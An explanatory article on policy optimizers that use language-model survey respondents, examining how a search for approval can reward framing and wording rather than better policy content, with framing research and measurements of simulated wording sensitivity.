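# Policy optimizers and the wording sensitivity of language-model survey respondents

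## How a search for publicly approved policy uses simulated respondents

A policy optimizer is a procedure that searches through possible policy proposals for the one that wins the most approval. Surveying real people takes time and money, so since about 2023 researchers and companies have been trying out simulated respondents. A large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict which words come next, answers survey questions in the role of a respondent. A city government could test a draft reform on a thousand simulated residents in an afternoon, see how many approve, change the draft and test it again. But simulated answers depend on how a proposal is phrased as well as on what it would do, so the search may improve the description of a policy without improving the policy itself.

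### From a persona to an approval figure

Survey researchers call this method silicon sampling. It starts with a persona, a description of one person that the model reads before the question. For *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) wrote personas for 2,012 people in Singapore who had answered the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs. Each persona uses 14 demographic facts about the person, such as age, religion, home language and job. The prompt opens with a passage adapted from the human interviewers' script, which describes a researcher's visit in 2020. The persona follows, then an instruction to answer according to it, and then a question with numbered options. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 replies with the question number and the number of its answer.

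Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes far more detailed personas, "digital twins" of real members of Pew's panel of randomly selected US adults. Each twin's profile includes the usual demographics, county of residence, union membership, vote choice and 71 more variables from an earlier survey of that person's political attitudes. Pew also had GPT-5.1 write a short "expert reflection" on what each profile implied. The twin answers one survey question at a time, and the program adds each answer to the prompt so that later answers can agree with earlier ones.

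A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and then draws one. Researchers can record what the model draws, which they call sampling. Lam and colleagues sampled 30 full sets of answers for every persona. Where the software exposes the probabilities, researchers can instead read them directly. If the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "approve" and 0.3 to "oppose", the persona counts as 70 percent in favour.

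Suppose, as an example, that a city has $10 million a year to spend on cheaper bus travel and must choose between two reforms. The half-fare reform would let residents below a set income ride for half the normal price. The monthly-cap reform would let any passenger who has spent $50 on fares in a month ride free until the month ends. One persona is a nurse who takes the bus to work, another a retired electrician who drives everywhere. The program shows both of them the text of the half-fare reform and asks whether they approve. The approval figure is then a weighted average:

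$$A(x) = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, p_i(x)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here *x* is the text shown, *p<sub>i</sub>(x)* is the share of persona *i*'s answers that approve of it, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is a weight for the number of real residents that persona *i* stands for. If the nurse persona approves in 24 of 30 samples and the electrician persona in 9 of 30, their shares are 0.8 and 0.3. In a city where 40 percent of adults resemble the nurse and 60 percent the electrician, simulated approval is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 50 percent. Pew Research Center weights its digital twins the way it weights a panel of real people, to correct for groups that the sample misses or that answer less often.

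Researchers disagree about how far to trust such a figure. Lam and colleagues found that simulated averages were moderately close to the human ones, typically missing by about 0.4 standard deviations, but simulated respondents gave the same answer as their human counterparts only around 40 percent of the time. The simulated answers also bunched together. Asked whether immigration fills important job vacancies, on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 2 (agree), real Singaporeans averaged 1.24 and simulated ones 2.00, so practically every persona agreed. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, concludes from Pew's own trial that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly.

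An optimizer can tolerate some of this error. If simulated approval runs ten points too high for every draft, the search still picks the right one, because it uses only the order of the drafts. Errors that favour one draft over another can make it pick the wrong one.

### When simulated respondents talk to each other

A focus group brings together typically six to ten people to discuss a topic under a moderator. Researchers use it to hear how people arrive at their views, which a survey with fixed questions cannot show. In the simulated version, a program gives each of several copies of a model a persona and lets them converse, with a human or another model as moderator. Each copy reads what the others have written before adding its own turn, so the answers are not independent, and an early complaint about paperwork can influence every later answer.

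A simulated discussion produces a transcript. The optimizer can then ask the participants to vote, or give the transcript to whoever is drafting the proposal as a list of objections. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the weaknesses of this format. Models drift away from their personas over a long conversation, and they produce too many moderate, agreeable opinions. The paper also discusses a 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which repeated sessions soon stopped yielding new points. A search that relies on simulated discussion may therefore stop producing new criticisms long before it has found all of the proposal's faults.

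### The search loop

With a way to measure approval in hand, the search itself is simple. For the bus fares it might run like this:

1. A language model or a civil servant drafts eight proposals, some for the half-fare reform and some for the monthly cap. They differ in their terms (a cap of $50 or $40, say).
2. The optimizer turns each draft into the paragraph that the respondents will read. Where the draft is already a paragraph of prose, nobody notices this step, yet it settles the name of the reform, the order of its benefits and costs, and the tone.
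3. The program puts each paragraph to all thousand personas and computes the approval figure.
4. The optimizer drops the low scorers and keeps or rewrites the high ones.
5. The surviving drafts start the next round, until approval stops rising or the budget runs out.

A search with twenty rounds of eight drafts needs 160 surveys. Lam and colleagues paid between half a cent and one cent for each simulated respondent's complete questionnaire. At that price, 160 surveys of a thousand respondents each would cost between $800 and $1,600. Few cities could afford to survey a thousand real residents about each of 160 drafts. The low price makes a long search possible, and it also lets the loop run from start to finish without any real residents. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists the difficulty of checking results among the main limits of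 policy simulation, because large real-world tests are expensive and hard to organise.

Step 4 can use methods that put very different amounts of optimization pressure on the approval figure. The simplest is best-of-*n* selection, in which the drafting model writes *n* proposals, the simulated respondents score them, and the optimizer picks the one with the highest score. The drafting model does not learn from the scores, and the search is limited to those *n* proposals.

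To guide revision, the program asks the nurse persona why it approves or objects, as well as asking for a score. The persona might answer that proving one's income sounds like a lot of paperwork. The drafting model then rewrites the proposal to meet the objection. It could change the reform itself by enrolling anyone who already receives housing support, or it could leave the procedure unchanged and call it "quick and easy". Both rewrites respond to the objection, and both may score higher in the next survey.

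Reinforcement learning changes the drafting model. After each batch of proposals, training adjusts the model's internal parameters, written θ, so that texts with above-average approval become more likely and texts with below-average approval less so. The aim is to maximise the average approval of whatever the model now writes:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\,[A(x)]$$

where π<sub>θ</sub> stands for the drafting model with parameters θ. Best-of-*n* with sixteen drafts looks at sixteen texts. Training of this kind may go through many thousands, and the model can pick up any feature of a text that raises approval, including features that no person has noticed or would defend.

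### Documented uses

The parts of this loop exist, but mostly separately. The most automated example is *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), where "policy" means a social media platform's own rules about which posts to recommend and how widely to show them. *PolicySim* simulates users who post, reply, follow and unfollow, using a model trained on real Twitter data to make them behave more like real users. It searches for good rules with a contextual bandit, a light form of reinforcement learning that picks one action at a time, such as showing a certain post to a certain user, and learns from the reward. One neural network predicts the reward of each action. Another estimates how far that prediction falls short, which steers the search towards options it has tried too little. The program ranks the actions by the sum of the two numbers.

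When Huang and colleagues rewarded friendly contact between simulated users of opposing views, the share of interactions that crossed the divide rose from 4 to 56 percent, and toxicity fell. When they rewarded a reduction in misinformation, the share of misinformed users fell from 40 to 24 percent. These gains were in simulation, and the rewards were based on behaviour. Nobody asked the simulated users whether they approved of the rules. The search also shifted the users' average stance in the cross-viewpoint test, although the reward contained no term for it. The test's topic was anti-abortion legislation, and on a scale from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour), the average stance was 0.014 under the original rules and 0.376 under the learned ones.

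Approval does decide the outcome in a simulation close to the bus example. In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, Yan, Dai and Nie (2025) had language models representing communities in Chicago and Houston vote on 27 packages, one for each combination of a low, medium or high transit fare, sales tax and driver fee. The winners broadly resembled the packages that a conventional transport model favoured, though the simulated voters disliked taxes more. Because the menu of amounts was fixed, no package could win through its wording. Yan and colleagues also describe an earlier planning system, by Ni and colleagues, that is closer to the full loop because simulated residents evaluate a plan and a planner model revises it in response.

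Governments have started to test texts on simulated audiences. *Before It Goes Public*, published by Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) in September 2026, presents an app named Echo. An officer pastes in a draft announcement, and personas built from the transcripts of real focus groups react to it. The team tried it on a sample Budget announcement about co-funding wage increases for lower-paid workers. A persona of a small-business owner objected to the cost and the regulatory burden. A "critical intellectual" persona asked what would change structurally once the three years of funding ended. GovTech notes that clearer text might answer the worry about cost, whereas the structural question is about the policy itself. Echo leaves the revision to the officer, and the agency treats the reactions as hypotheses to test in real focus groups.

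There is less evidence of actual use by political parties. Key (2026), in *It's kind of like magic*, reports that the polling start-up Aaru claims to help select candidates, and that another firm, Prime Radiant, says it is preparing a tool for canvassers in a British mayoral election. The same article gives a better-documented example of simulated opinion reaching the public. In March 2026 the news site Axios cited an Aaru figure on trust in doctors and nurses, at first without saying that it came from a simulation.

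Novelli and colleagues wrote a decision matrix for party strategists that sets out when simulated focus groups are acceptable. The first consideration is the party's purpose. If the party wants to learn how voters form and justify their views in conversation, it must use a group of real people, however low the stakes. If it only wants to compare messages, the answer depends on how serious a mistake would be and how well the simulation is grounded in data about actual voters. Bare personas are enough for internal brainstorming. Choices that steer the campaign require personas built on voter data, preferably with a round of human correction. For paid advertising and targeting, human correction is required, and the party must also test the message on real people before releasing it. In an invented scenario illustrating the rules, simulated swing voters respond most to message A, but live groups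 respond most to message B.

The same paper contains two warnings that apply closely to policy optimizers. A faction inside a party may keep commissioning simulations until one supports its position, which amounts to best-of-*n* selection among surveys instead of drafts. And because testing variants costs so little, a party may gradually move from testing its proposals to choosing their content by predicted popularity.

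That last step would complete the loop for public policy. Suppose the city takes it, and simulated approval of the half-fare reform rises from 50 to 63 percent after twenty rounds. The winning text may extend the discount to more people or remove the paperwork. Or it may keep the original income limit, discount and application form, but give them a warmer name and mention the cost in the last sentence. The survey result is 63 percent either way, so we can't tell from the approval figure alone whether the policy improved or only its wording changed.

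## Telling wording apart from policy content

Treating approval as a function of two inputs, *A(c, d)*, helps separate the effect of a reform from the effect of its description. The input *c* is the policy content, meaning the reform's rules, amounts, beneficiaries, costs and enforcement. The input *d* is a way of describing the reform, much like instructions to a writer about what to call it, which facts to put first and what tone to take. A writer who applies *d* to *c* produces the text that respondents read.

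A content effect is the change in approval when the reform changes and the instructions stay the same. A wording effect is the change when the instructions change and the reform stays the same:

$$\text{content effect} = A(c_2, d) - A(c_1, d) \qquad \text{wording effect} = A(c, d_2) - A(c, d_1)$$

Two different reforms can't share one text, but they can share one set of instructions, and that makes a fair comparison possible.

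### Crossing reforms with descriptions

Suppose the city describes each of its two bus reforms in two ways. The neutral instructions ask for the plain terms in a fixed order: who pays less, how much less, how to get the discount, what it costs the city. The tuned instructions ask for a warm name, a grateful passenger in the first sentence and the cost in the last. That makes four texts, with these invented approval figures:

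| | Neutral description | Tuned wording |
|---|---|---|
| Half-fare reform | 48 | 66 |
| Monthly-cap reform | 55 | 60 |

A policy optimizer picks the reform with the highest number in the table, which is the half-fare reform. Under the neutral description, however, the monthly cap leads by seven points. The tuned wording reversed their order by adding 18 points to the half-fare reform and only 5 to the cap. If it had added 18 points to both, the result would have overstated the cap's popularity, but the optimizer would still have picked the cap.

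A search can easily miss the reversal because it rewrites only the drafts that look promising and doesn't fill in the whole table. It may end up comparing the tuned half-fare text (66) with a neutral text about the cap (55), and the 11-point gap then looks like a difference between the two reforms. If the city also has the score for the neutral half-fare text (48), it can split the gap into a content effect of 48 − 55 = −7 and a wording effect of 66 − 48 = +18. This is the crossing test, which describes every reform in every style of wording and compares reforms only when the style is the same.

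The city could also split the 11 points using the tuned text about the cap, which gives a wording effect of 60 − 55 = +5 and a content effect of 66 − 60 = +6. Both splits are correct. The difference between the half-fare reform and the cap depends on which style of description the city uses, which statisticians call an interaction. So the crossing test shows that the ranking depends on wording, but it doesn't prove that people really prefer the cap. To conclude that, the city needs a reason to trust the neutral column more. It might have one if readers of the neutral text noticed the application form and the cost, and readers of the tuned text mostly didn't.

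### The same facts and different facts

The classic example of a wording effect is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72 percent chose the certain programme. Other students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain programme.

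Researchers call this equivalence framing, since both versions give the same facts. Besides gains and losses, Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, counts a change of scale, such as giving a price per day instead of per year. A city could tell passengers either that they will never pay more than $50 a month or that they will never pay more than $600 a year.

Such effects violate a principle that Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, call invariance. If people recognise two versions of a choice as equivalent when they see them together, they should prefer the same option when they see either version alone. People seem to accept this principle but still violate it. Respondents who answered both versions of the disease problem within a few minutes still tended to switch answers, and they were puzzled when someone pointed out the conflict. After rereading,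 they wanted to keep both answers and also to be consistent.

Emphasis framing stresses different facts about the same thing. Druckman (2001) gives the example of a Ku Klux Klan rally, which people judge differently depending on whether they read about it as a matter of free speech or of public safety. For the half-fare reform, one text might explain that poorer residents could afford to reach a hospital, and another that fewer cars would block the main road, and both can be true. According to a review that Brugman co-wrote, nine in ten of the frames tested in political communication experiments are emphasis frames. Emphasis framing is probably more useful to an optimizer than equivalence framing, because there are many true facts about any reform and a paragraph has room for only a few.

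Invariance doesn't determine how to judge the effects of emphasis. A resident who learns about the main road has a new and possibly good reason to approve. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, defend even responses to equivalence framing, because a listener learns something from a speaker's choice of words beyond the literal facts. If speakers are more likely to use phrase A when some further fact holds, hearing phrase A should make a listener more confident of that fact than hearing phrase B would. Two phrases can therefore be logically equivalent without being what they call information equivalent.

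Suppose officials can write either that a discount "covers 30 percent of adults" or that it "leaves out 70 percent". They use "covers" for 60 percent of schemes that have recently grown and 20 percent of those that haven't. A reader who initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the scheme has grown should raise that to 75 percent after reading "covers" and lower it to 33 percent after reading "leaves out". This is a framing effect, but the reader has made no error, because the officials' choice of wording is evidence about whether the scheme has grown.

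This defence depends on how people ordinarily choose their words, but an optimizer chooses whichever wording scores higher. It writes "covers" whether the scheme has grown or shrunk, so the phrase carries no information about growth and the reader's estimate should stay at 50 percent. A reader who doesn't know that a search picked the phrase will still raise the estimate to 75 percent, so text selected for approval can mislead readers through an inference that makes sense in ordinary conversation.

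### When a change of text changes the policy

A rewrite has changed only the wording if an official would do the same work after the city adopted it. Charging a different fare, enrolling a different person or demanding a different document would mean the content had changed.

A gain from wording is wording exploitation only if the policy content doesn't justify it. One way to check is to imagine the respondents then reading the full terms of the reform, including its costs and conditions. If the gain would disappear, it depended on something the text hid or blurred. This check settles most of the hard cases, but it isn't perfect, since the people in the disease experiment had all the facts and still changed their choices when the wording changed.

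The optimizer might add a true fact to the text, such as that some residents now miss medical appointments because they can't afford the bus. This is a change in wording, because the official's work stays the same. But the fact bears on what the reform would achieve, and the gain in approval may well persist when respondents read the full terms. However, if the optimizer searches through fifty true facts and keeps the three that raise approval, the text is accurate but one-sided. A fair comparison would also include three well-chosen facts in favor of the monthly cap.

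Leaving out the cost also counts as a change of wording under the official's test, since the city still spends the $10 million. But respondents who assume that the reform costs little are approving of a policy that nobody has proposed. This is the clearest case of exploitation, and it doesn't require a false statement.

Calling a tax a contribution is harder to classify. Suppose a small payroll tax pays for the cheaper fares and the optimizer renames it a "transport contribution". If the same people owe the same amounts, only the wording has changed. In many countries, however, the word "contribution" suggests that the payer earns something in return or that the money goes into a reserved fund. If the proposal doesn't set up such a fund, the new name has led respondents to answer as if it did. If the drafting model also writes a reserved fund into the rules, the reform itself has changed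 and should be scored again.

The definition fails in a different way when a promise is vague. Suppose "residents earning under $25,000" becomes "those who need it most". Each persona can now assume the income limit it prefers. If 30 percent of residents would approve only with a low limit and another 30 percent only with a high one, the vague text can get 60 percent approval, although no single limit would get more than 30. The text no longer specifies one reform *c*, so *A(c, d)* has no single value. The content has also changed under the official's test, because an official who had a fixed limit to apply now has to choose one.

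A wording effect does no harm when the new wording simply explains the policy more clearly. For example, a persona might object to the monthly cap because it expects paperwork, until new text explains that the fare card counts the trips automatically. The rules are the same, and the objection rested on a misreading. GovTech made a similar distinction between unclear text and disputed policy in its trial of Echo. But clarifications can also lower approval. An optimizer keeps only the ones that raise it, so a draft may end up very clear about the policy's benefits and vague about everything else.

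### The limits of a neutral description

Whoever writes out a policy's full terms also has to make choices. In a city of 500,000 adults, $10 million a year is also $20 per adult, or about five cents a day. All of these figures are accurate, and none is obviously the right one to use. Kahneman and Tversky ran into the same difficulty when they considered translating every problem into one standard form, since it isn't clear whether people should judge a public health policy by all deaths, by deaths from disease, or by deaths from the particular disease it targets.

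A sentence that says two things are equal can still favour one of them. For *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 597 US adults a report that the sexes do equally well at maths. Some read that girls do just as well as boys, others that boys do just as well as girls. Everyone then had to choose which sex is naturally more skilled. Among those who didn't name the sentence as an influence on their answer, 77 percent chose boys after reading the first version, which makes boys the standard of comparison, and 35 percent did after reading the second. Among those who did name it, the figures were 51 and 29 percent. Similarly, a text that calls the half-fare reform "as simple as the monthly cap" makes the cap the standard of simplicity.

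Residents may not have a settled opinion for a neutral description to bring out. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue that reasonable people often have incomplete preferences. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact price in mind. Likewise, a resident may want low fares for the poor and simple fares for everyone without having decided how much of one to give up for the other. If one description brings low fares to mind and another brings simplicity to mind, the resident may choose differently each time without making a mistake.

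The table's neutral column is therefore a convention. A reasonable convention would require each reform's description to include every term that matters to residents, in the same order and units, and to be written by someone who hasn't seen any scores. Kahneman and Tversky also advise testing a preference by framing the problem in more than one way. If the monthly cap leads under several plain descriptions by different writers, the city can rely on that result. If the leader depends on the description, the residents probably have no firm ranking of the two reforms, and the city will have to choose on other grounds.

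### Luck, simulator error and faithful copying

Suppose the tuned half-fare text has just scored 66 and the neutral one 48. It's tempting to call the extra 18 points an error of the simulation, but they could have arisen in quite different ways. In the simplest case it was a lucky draw: the sampled answers happened to come out well. In another, the simulator has a quirk that people don't share, such as a liking for the word "evidence-based" that it picked up in training. Or the simulator may have copied people faithfully, because real residents would also have warmed to the tuned text. Invented figures for a pure case of each show how the city could tell them apart:

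| Cause of the 66 | Simulated approval, tuned text, new sample | Real approval, tuned text | Real approval, neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky draw | 49 | 49 | 48 |
| Simulator error | 66 | 49 | 48 |
| Faithful copy | 66 | 66 | 48 |

Repeating the survey with fresh samples can show whether a gain in approval was luck. With a thousand personas and one answer from each, the standard error of an approval figure is at most 1.6 percentage points, so an 18-point gain is very unlikely to be luck. With thirty personas, the standard error can reach 9 points, and the same gain might be luck. Fresh samples don't reveal simulator error, because the same error recurs in every sample, so the city has to ask real people to detect it.

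*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to worry about simulator error in particular. The paper models a seller who chooses a slogan for a clothing line and a rule for which products to discount. The slogan is the framing, and customers treat the discounts as information about quality. A language model predicts what customers will believe after reading a slogan and searches for better slogans. Dütting and colleagues prove that when the discount rule is fixed and the seller can change only the slogan, even a tiny error in the predicted belief can generally cause a large loss, because a customer at the threshold of buying may end up on the wrong side of it. When the seller can design the discount rule along with the slogan, the loss stays in proportion to the error.

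The parallel with public policy is loose, because the discounts in this model are signals about the product, while a reform's terms are the product itself. Approving or opposing a reform involves a similar threshold, but averaging over a thousand different personas should smooth out much of the jump. Still, the result suggests that a search that can change only the wording depends more on the simulator's accuracy than one that can also change something else.

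If the simulation accurately copies people's sensitivity to wording, asking real people about the winning text won't reveal the problem. They give it 66 percent, just as the simulation did, and the city may take this as proof that the method works. The city finds the problem only if it also asks real people about the neutral text, and does the same for the monthly cap.

### A perfect simulator

A simulator with no random error and no quirks would return, for any text, exactly the approval figure that the city would get by surveying every adult resident. Could an optimizer that used it still exploit wording?

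A perfect simulator would not change the optimizer's choice as long as real residents respond to wording, and they do. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, cite a large experiment in which a single model-written message shifted people's policy attitudes by about 6 percentage points compared with a control group. If real residents would answer as in the table of the two reforms, a perfect simulator would give the tuned half-fare text 66, and the optimizer would still pick the half-fare reform.

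The problem is the objective the city gave the search, which was to find the highest *A(c, d)* over all reforms *c* and all descriptions *d*. The city wanted to know which reform residents would favour under a fair description, and that requires holding *d* fixed while *c* varies. A better simulator might make things worse, because the search would spend less effort on phrases that impress only language models and find more that work on people.

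However, the perfect simulator would also report the 48, the 55 and the 60 correctly. The city could therefore easily detect wording exploitation by running the crossing test on every draft for a few dollars.

### The objection that persuasion is legitimate

Someone might object that none of this is exploitation, since politicians have always given their bills attractive names and led with the benefits, and voters expect it. Druckman quotes the political scientist John Zaller's remark that people sometimes discuss framing by elites "in conspiratorial tones", as if a healthy democracy would have none. A reform also has to win support before it can help anyone. If good presentation can raise support for the half-fare reform to 66 percent but support for the cap only to 60, the half-fare reform may be the better choice for a city that wants to pass a reform. McKenzie and colleagues add that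 people in experiments often see nothing unreasonable in answering differently under different frames, and that hearing the arguments for and against invariance hardly changes their minds.

Much of this is right. If the city has already decided on the half-fare reform and wants to know how to present it, the tuned figure is the relevant one. Even then, it is probably too high to predict how a campaign would turn out, because opponents will write their own texts and put the cost in the first sentence.

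But the city in this example was using approval as evidence about which reform to spend $10 million on. Noels and colleagues define persuasion, in their survey, as an intentional attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified direction. Persuading voters is legitimate in a campaign, but it distorts a measurement of their opinions. If the city tunes its question until 66 percent approve, it has learned how to raise the approval figure and can't then cite that figure as a reason for choosing the reform.

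The city can still tune its announcement to persuade residents after it has used the neutral figures to choose between the reforms. In the invented table, it would adopt the monthly cap, which residents preferred when they were shown the costs. The cap would launch with 60 percent approval, six points less than the half-fare reform would have had at launch.

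## How far simulated answers move when only the wording changes

Real people respond to wording too, so simulated answers can shift with wording and still be accurate, provided they shift by about as much as real answers do. If a rewording moves real residents' answers by three points and simulated residents' answers by eighteen, a policy optimizer will favor rewordings that do little to change real opinion.

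### Wording and order effects in human surveys

In 1941 the pollster Donald Rugg asked one sample of Americans whether the country should forbid public speeches against democracy, and another whether it should allow them. Among people with an opinion, 54 percent would forbid the speeches, but 75 percent would not allow them. Forbidding a speech and not allowing it mean the same thing, so the gap is an example of equivalence framing. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s for *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) and again found a large gap.

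They also repeated a 1948 experiment on question order. In the original, 37 percent of Americans said they would let Communist reporters into the country when interviewers asked about that first, compared with 73 percent when interviewers had just asked whether American reporters should be free to work in Communist countries. By 1980 the figures were 55 and 75 percent. The usual explanation is that people who have just claimed a right for their own side feel bound to grant it to the other.

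The best-known wording effect comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults. Since 1984 it has asked some respondents whether the country spends too little on "welfare" and others whether it spends too little on "assistance to the poor". In the mid-1980s, about 20 to 25 percent said the country spent too little on welfare, while about 64 percent said it spent too little on assistance to the poor. It's debatable whether this 40-point gap is purely an effect of wording. "Welfare" may bring to mind particular programmes and people who stay on them for years, so the two groups may have been judging different policies. The same difficulty arises when an optimizer renames a tax a "contribution".

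These experiments became famous because their effects were large, but many of the other changes that Schuman and Presser tried made little difference. A simulation therefore has to reproduce both the occasional phrase's 40-point effect on people's answers and the very small effects of many other phrases.

### Answer order, labels and small changes to the prompt

Early tests found that language models responded to features that people barely notice. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models. The order and labels of the options strongly influenced the answers. For example, models tended to pick whichever option was labeled A. When the researchers shuffled the options to cancel this out, the answers were close to uniformly random in both large and small models.

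Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models on question changes known to sway people, including the switch from "forbid" to "allow" (*Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, 2024). The models generally did not shift the way people do, particularly those trained further on human ratings of their answers. Where a model did shift in the human direction, it also reacted to changes, such as typing errors, that have no significant effect on people. A city could therefore learn very little from a simulated wording effect, even one that matches the direction of the human effect.

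Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT play American survey respondents and rate their feelings towards social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those of real respondents. But small changes to the prompt altered the spread of answers, and the same prompt gave different results three months later. A city that repeated its search after the provider had updated the model might end up with a different reform.

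These studies used models that are now old, and later results are more favourable. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had models answer questions from a large US election survey and vote on bills from Congress, with the answer options in different orders. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

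$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of answers that match and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share that would match by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Across 31 models, the median kappa after shuffling was 0.88 on the 2022 survey questions and 0.81 on the bills. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored about zero on both, much like the models in the earlier studies.

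Aldahoul and colleagues then reworded the instruction that tells a model to answer as a US voter. Across 33 models and three rewordings, agreement with the original answers averaged a kappa of 0.765. It fell to 0.717 when they dropped the role and to 0.621 when they asked the model to answer as a language model. If a model gives each of two answers equally often, a kappa of 0.765 means 88 percent of its answers stay the same. Repeating an identical prompt typically gave a kappa above 0.95, so the rewording rather than chance probably accounts for most of the changed answers. Newer models weren't reliably more consistent. GPT-4o scored 0.96, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.80 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.76. The averages exclude models that often gave no usable answer.

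This is good evidence against the view that slight changes of phrasing make simulated opinions unreliable. It is weaker evidence about policy optimizers, because the rewordings changed the instruction and kept the policy question the same, while an optimizer keeps the instruction and rewrites the description of the policy. The rewordings were also neutral and weren't selected for raising approval. Kappa also doesn't measure the direction of a change. If the 12 percent of answers that change split evenly between approval and opposition, the approval figure doesn't change, but if they all change to approval, it rises by 12 points.

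In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) asked simulated respondents 14 policy questions, then asked them again in different words with the same meaning. They measured reliability as the correlation between a respondent's first and second answers, and expressed it as a percentage of the reliability of real people who answered the same questions ten days apart. With the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the usual kinds of persona reached only 32 to 44 percent of human reliability when the questions were reworded and 33 to 59 percent when they were identical, so most of the inconsistency was present without any rewording.

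Much of the movement in simulated answers was random. Simulated respondents switched sides of the scale in 15 to 18 percent of cases between two draws from the same prompt, while real people did so in 8.1 percent of cases over the ten days. Random switches largely cancel out in an average over a thousand personas, but a shared wording shift, in which a phrase pushes most personas in the same direction, does not.

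### A framing experiment with simulated respondents

The most direct measurement of such shifts uses an experiment by the political scientists Hopkins and Mummolo, which Coppock later repeated with larger samples. Participants rated federal spending in five areas. Four groups first each read a news-style passage on a different topic (crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus), and a control group read no passage.

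Bang and colleagues ran the same experiment on simulated respondents, with 400 for each of the four passages. The plain version of each persona gave age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. To measure each effect, the researchers subtracted the control group's average from the framed group's average and divided the result by the standard deviation of the human control group's answers. Four passages and five spending areas give twenty effects. The table shows the average effect of a passage on its own topic and the correlation between the twenty simulated effects and the twenty human ones.

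| Respondents | Effect on the passage's own topic (standard deviations) | Multiple of the human effect | Correlation with the human pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.10 | 1 | |
| Qwen, plain personas | 0.64 | 6.3 | 0.85 |
| Qwen, richer personas | 0.39 | 3.8 | 0.84 |
| Gemma, plain personas | 0.45 | 4.4 | 0.59 |
| Gemma, richer personas | 0.31 | 3.1 | 0.70 |

If opinions follow a bell curve and half the respondents favour more spending before they read anything, a shift of 0.10 standard deviations raises that share by about 4 percentage points. The shift among plain Gemma personas would raise it by about 17 points, and the shift among plain Qwen personas by about 24.

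The high correlation for Qwen means that passages with larger effects on people tended to have larger effects on simulated respondents too. It doesn't measure whether the simulated effects are the right size, since effects exactly six times the human ones would still give a perfect correlation of 1. Part of the pattern may be easy to get right, because any simulator that connects crime stories with crime spending will reproduce some of it. The pattern may be enough for a city that has chosen its reform and only wants the better of two announcements. A search that compares different reforms in different wordings also requires accurate effect sizes.

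The typical error (root mean square) across the twenty effects was 0.44 standard deviations for plain Qwen personas and 0.15 for the best method, the richer Gemma personas. Even 0.15 is larger than the average effect of a passage on real people.

Matching the simulation to a real poll didn't reduce the framing effect. Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated control group's answers to match the distribution of real people's answers, then applied the same adjustment to the framed groups. The effect for plain Qwen personas rose slightly, from 0.64 to 0.69. A city's simulator could therefore match last month's poll on every question and still greatly overstate the effect of a new phrase.

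The richer personas in the table are the latent-predisposition personas of the paper's title. Each has a level of political engagement, a rating for each of six broad values, such as tradition and security, and a position on each issue that is more liberal or more conservative than others in the same party. Personas who follow politics closely keep to the party line, and the others depart from it more often, as research on real voters would suggest. The program draws all these traits at random, without using any individual's survey answers. The richer personas cut the average reaction to a passage by about 40 percent in Qwen and 30 percent in Gemma, but simulated effects were still three to four times too large.

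The experiment is limited as evidence about policy wording, partly because Bang and colleagues ran it on two open models and not on GPT-6.1-Sol, the frontier model they used in other tests. It also concerns emphasis framing, since the passages gave respondents something new to think about while the spending questions stayed the same. An optimizer that chooses which true facts to put first is doing something similar, but one that replaces "welfare" with "assistance to the poor" is not. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the welfare gap among real people is about 1.1 standard deviations, larger than any average in the table. The sixfold exaggeration therefore applies to these passages, and there is no reason to expect the same factor for every phrase.

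### Chatbots that persuade simulated people

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, found even greater exaggeration in a different setting. They tried to encourage environmentally friendly behaviour in three groups of about 1,200: real American adults, simulated copies built from those adults' traits, and simulated people with invented profiles. Everyone answered a questionnaire, then either read a fixed statement or chatted with a bot for up to five rounds, and then answered again. The table gives some of the average changes, on scales from 0 to 1.

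| Outcome | Real people | Copies of real people | Invented profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policy | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.101 |
| Environmental intentions | 0.007 | 0.107 | 0.187 |
| Sustainable consumption | 0.017 | 0.139 | 0.246 |

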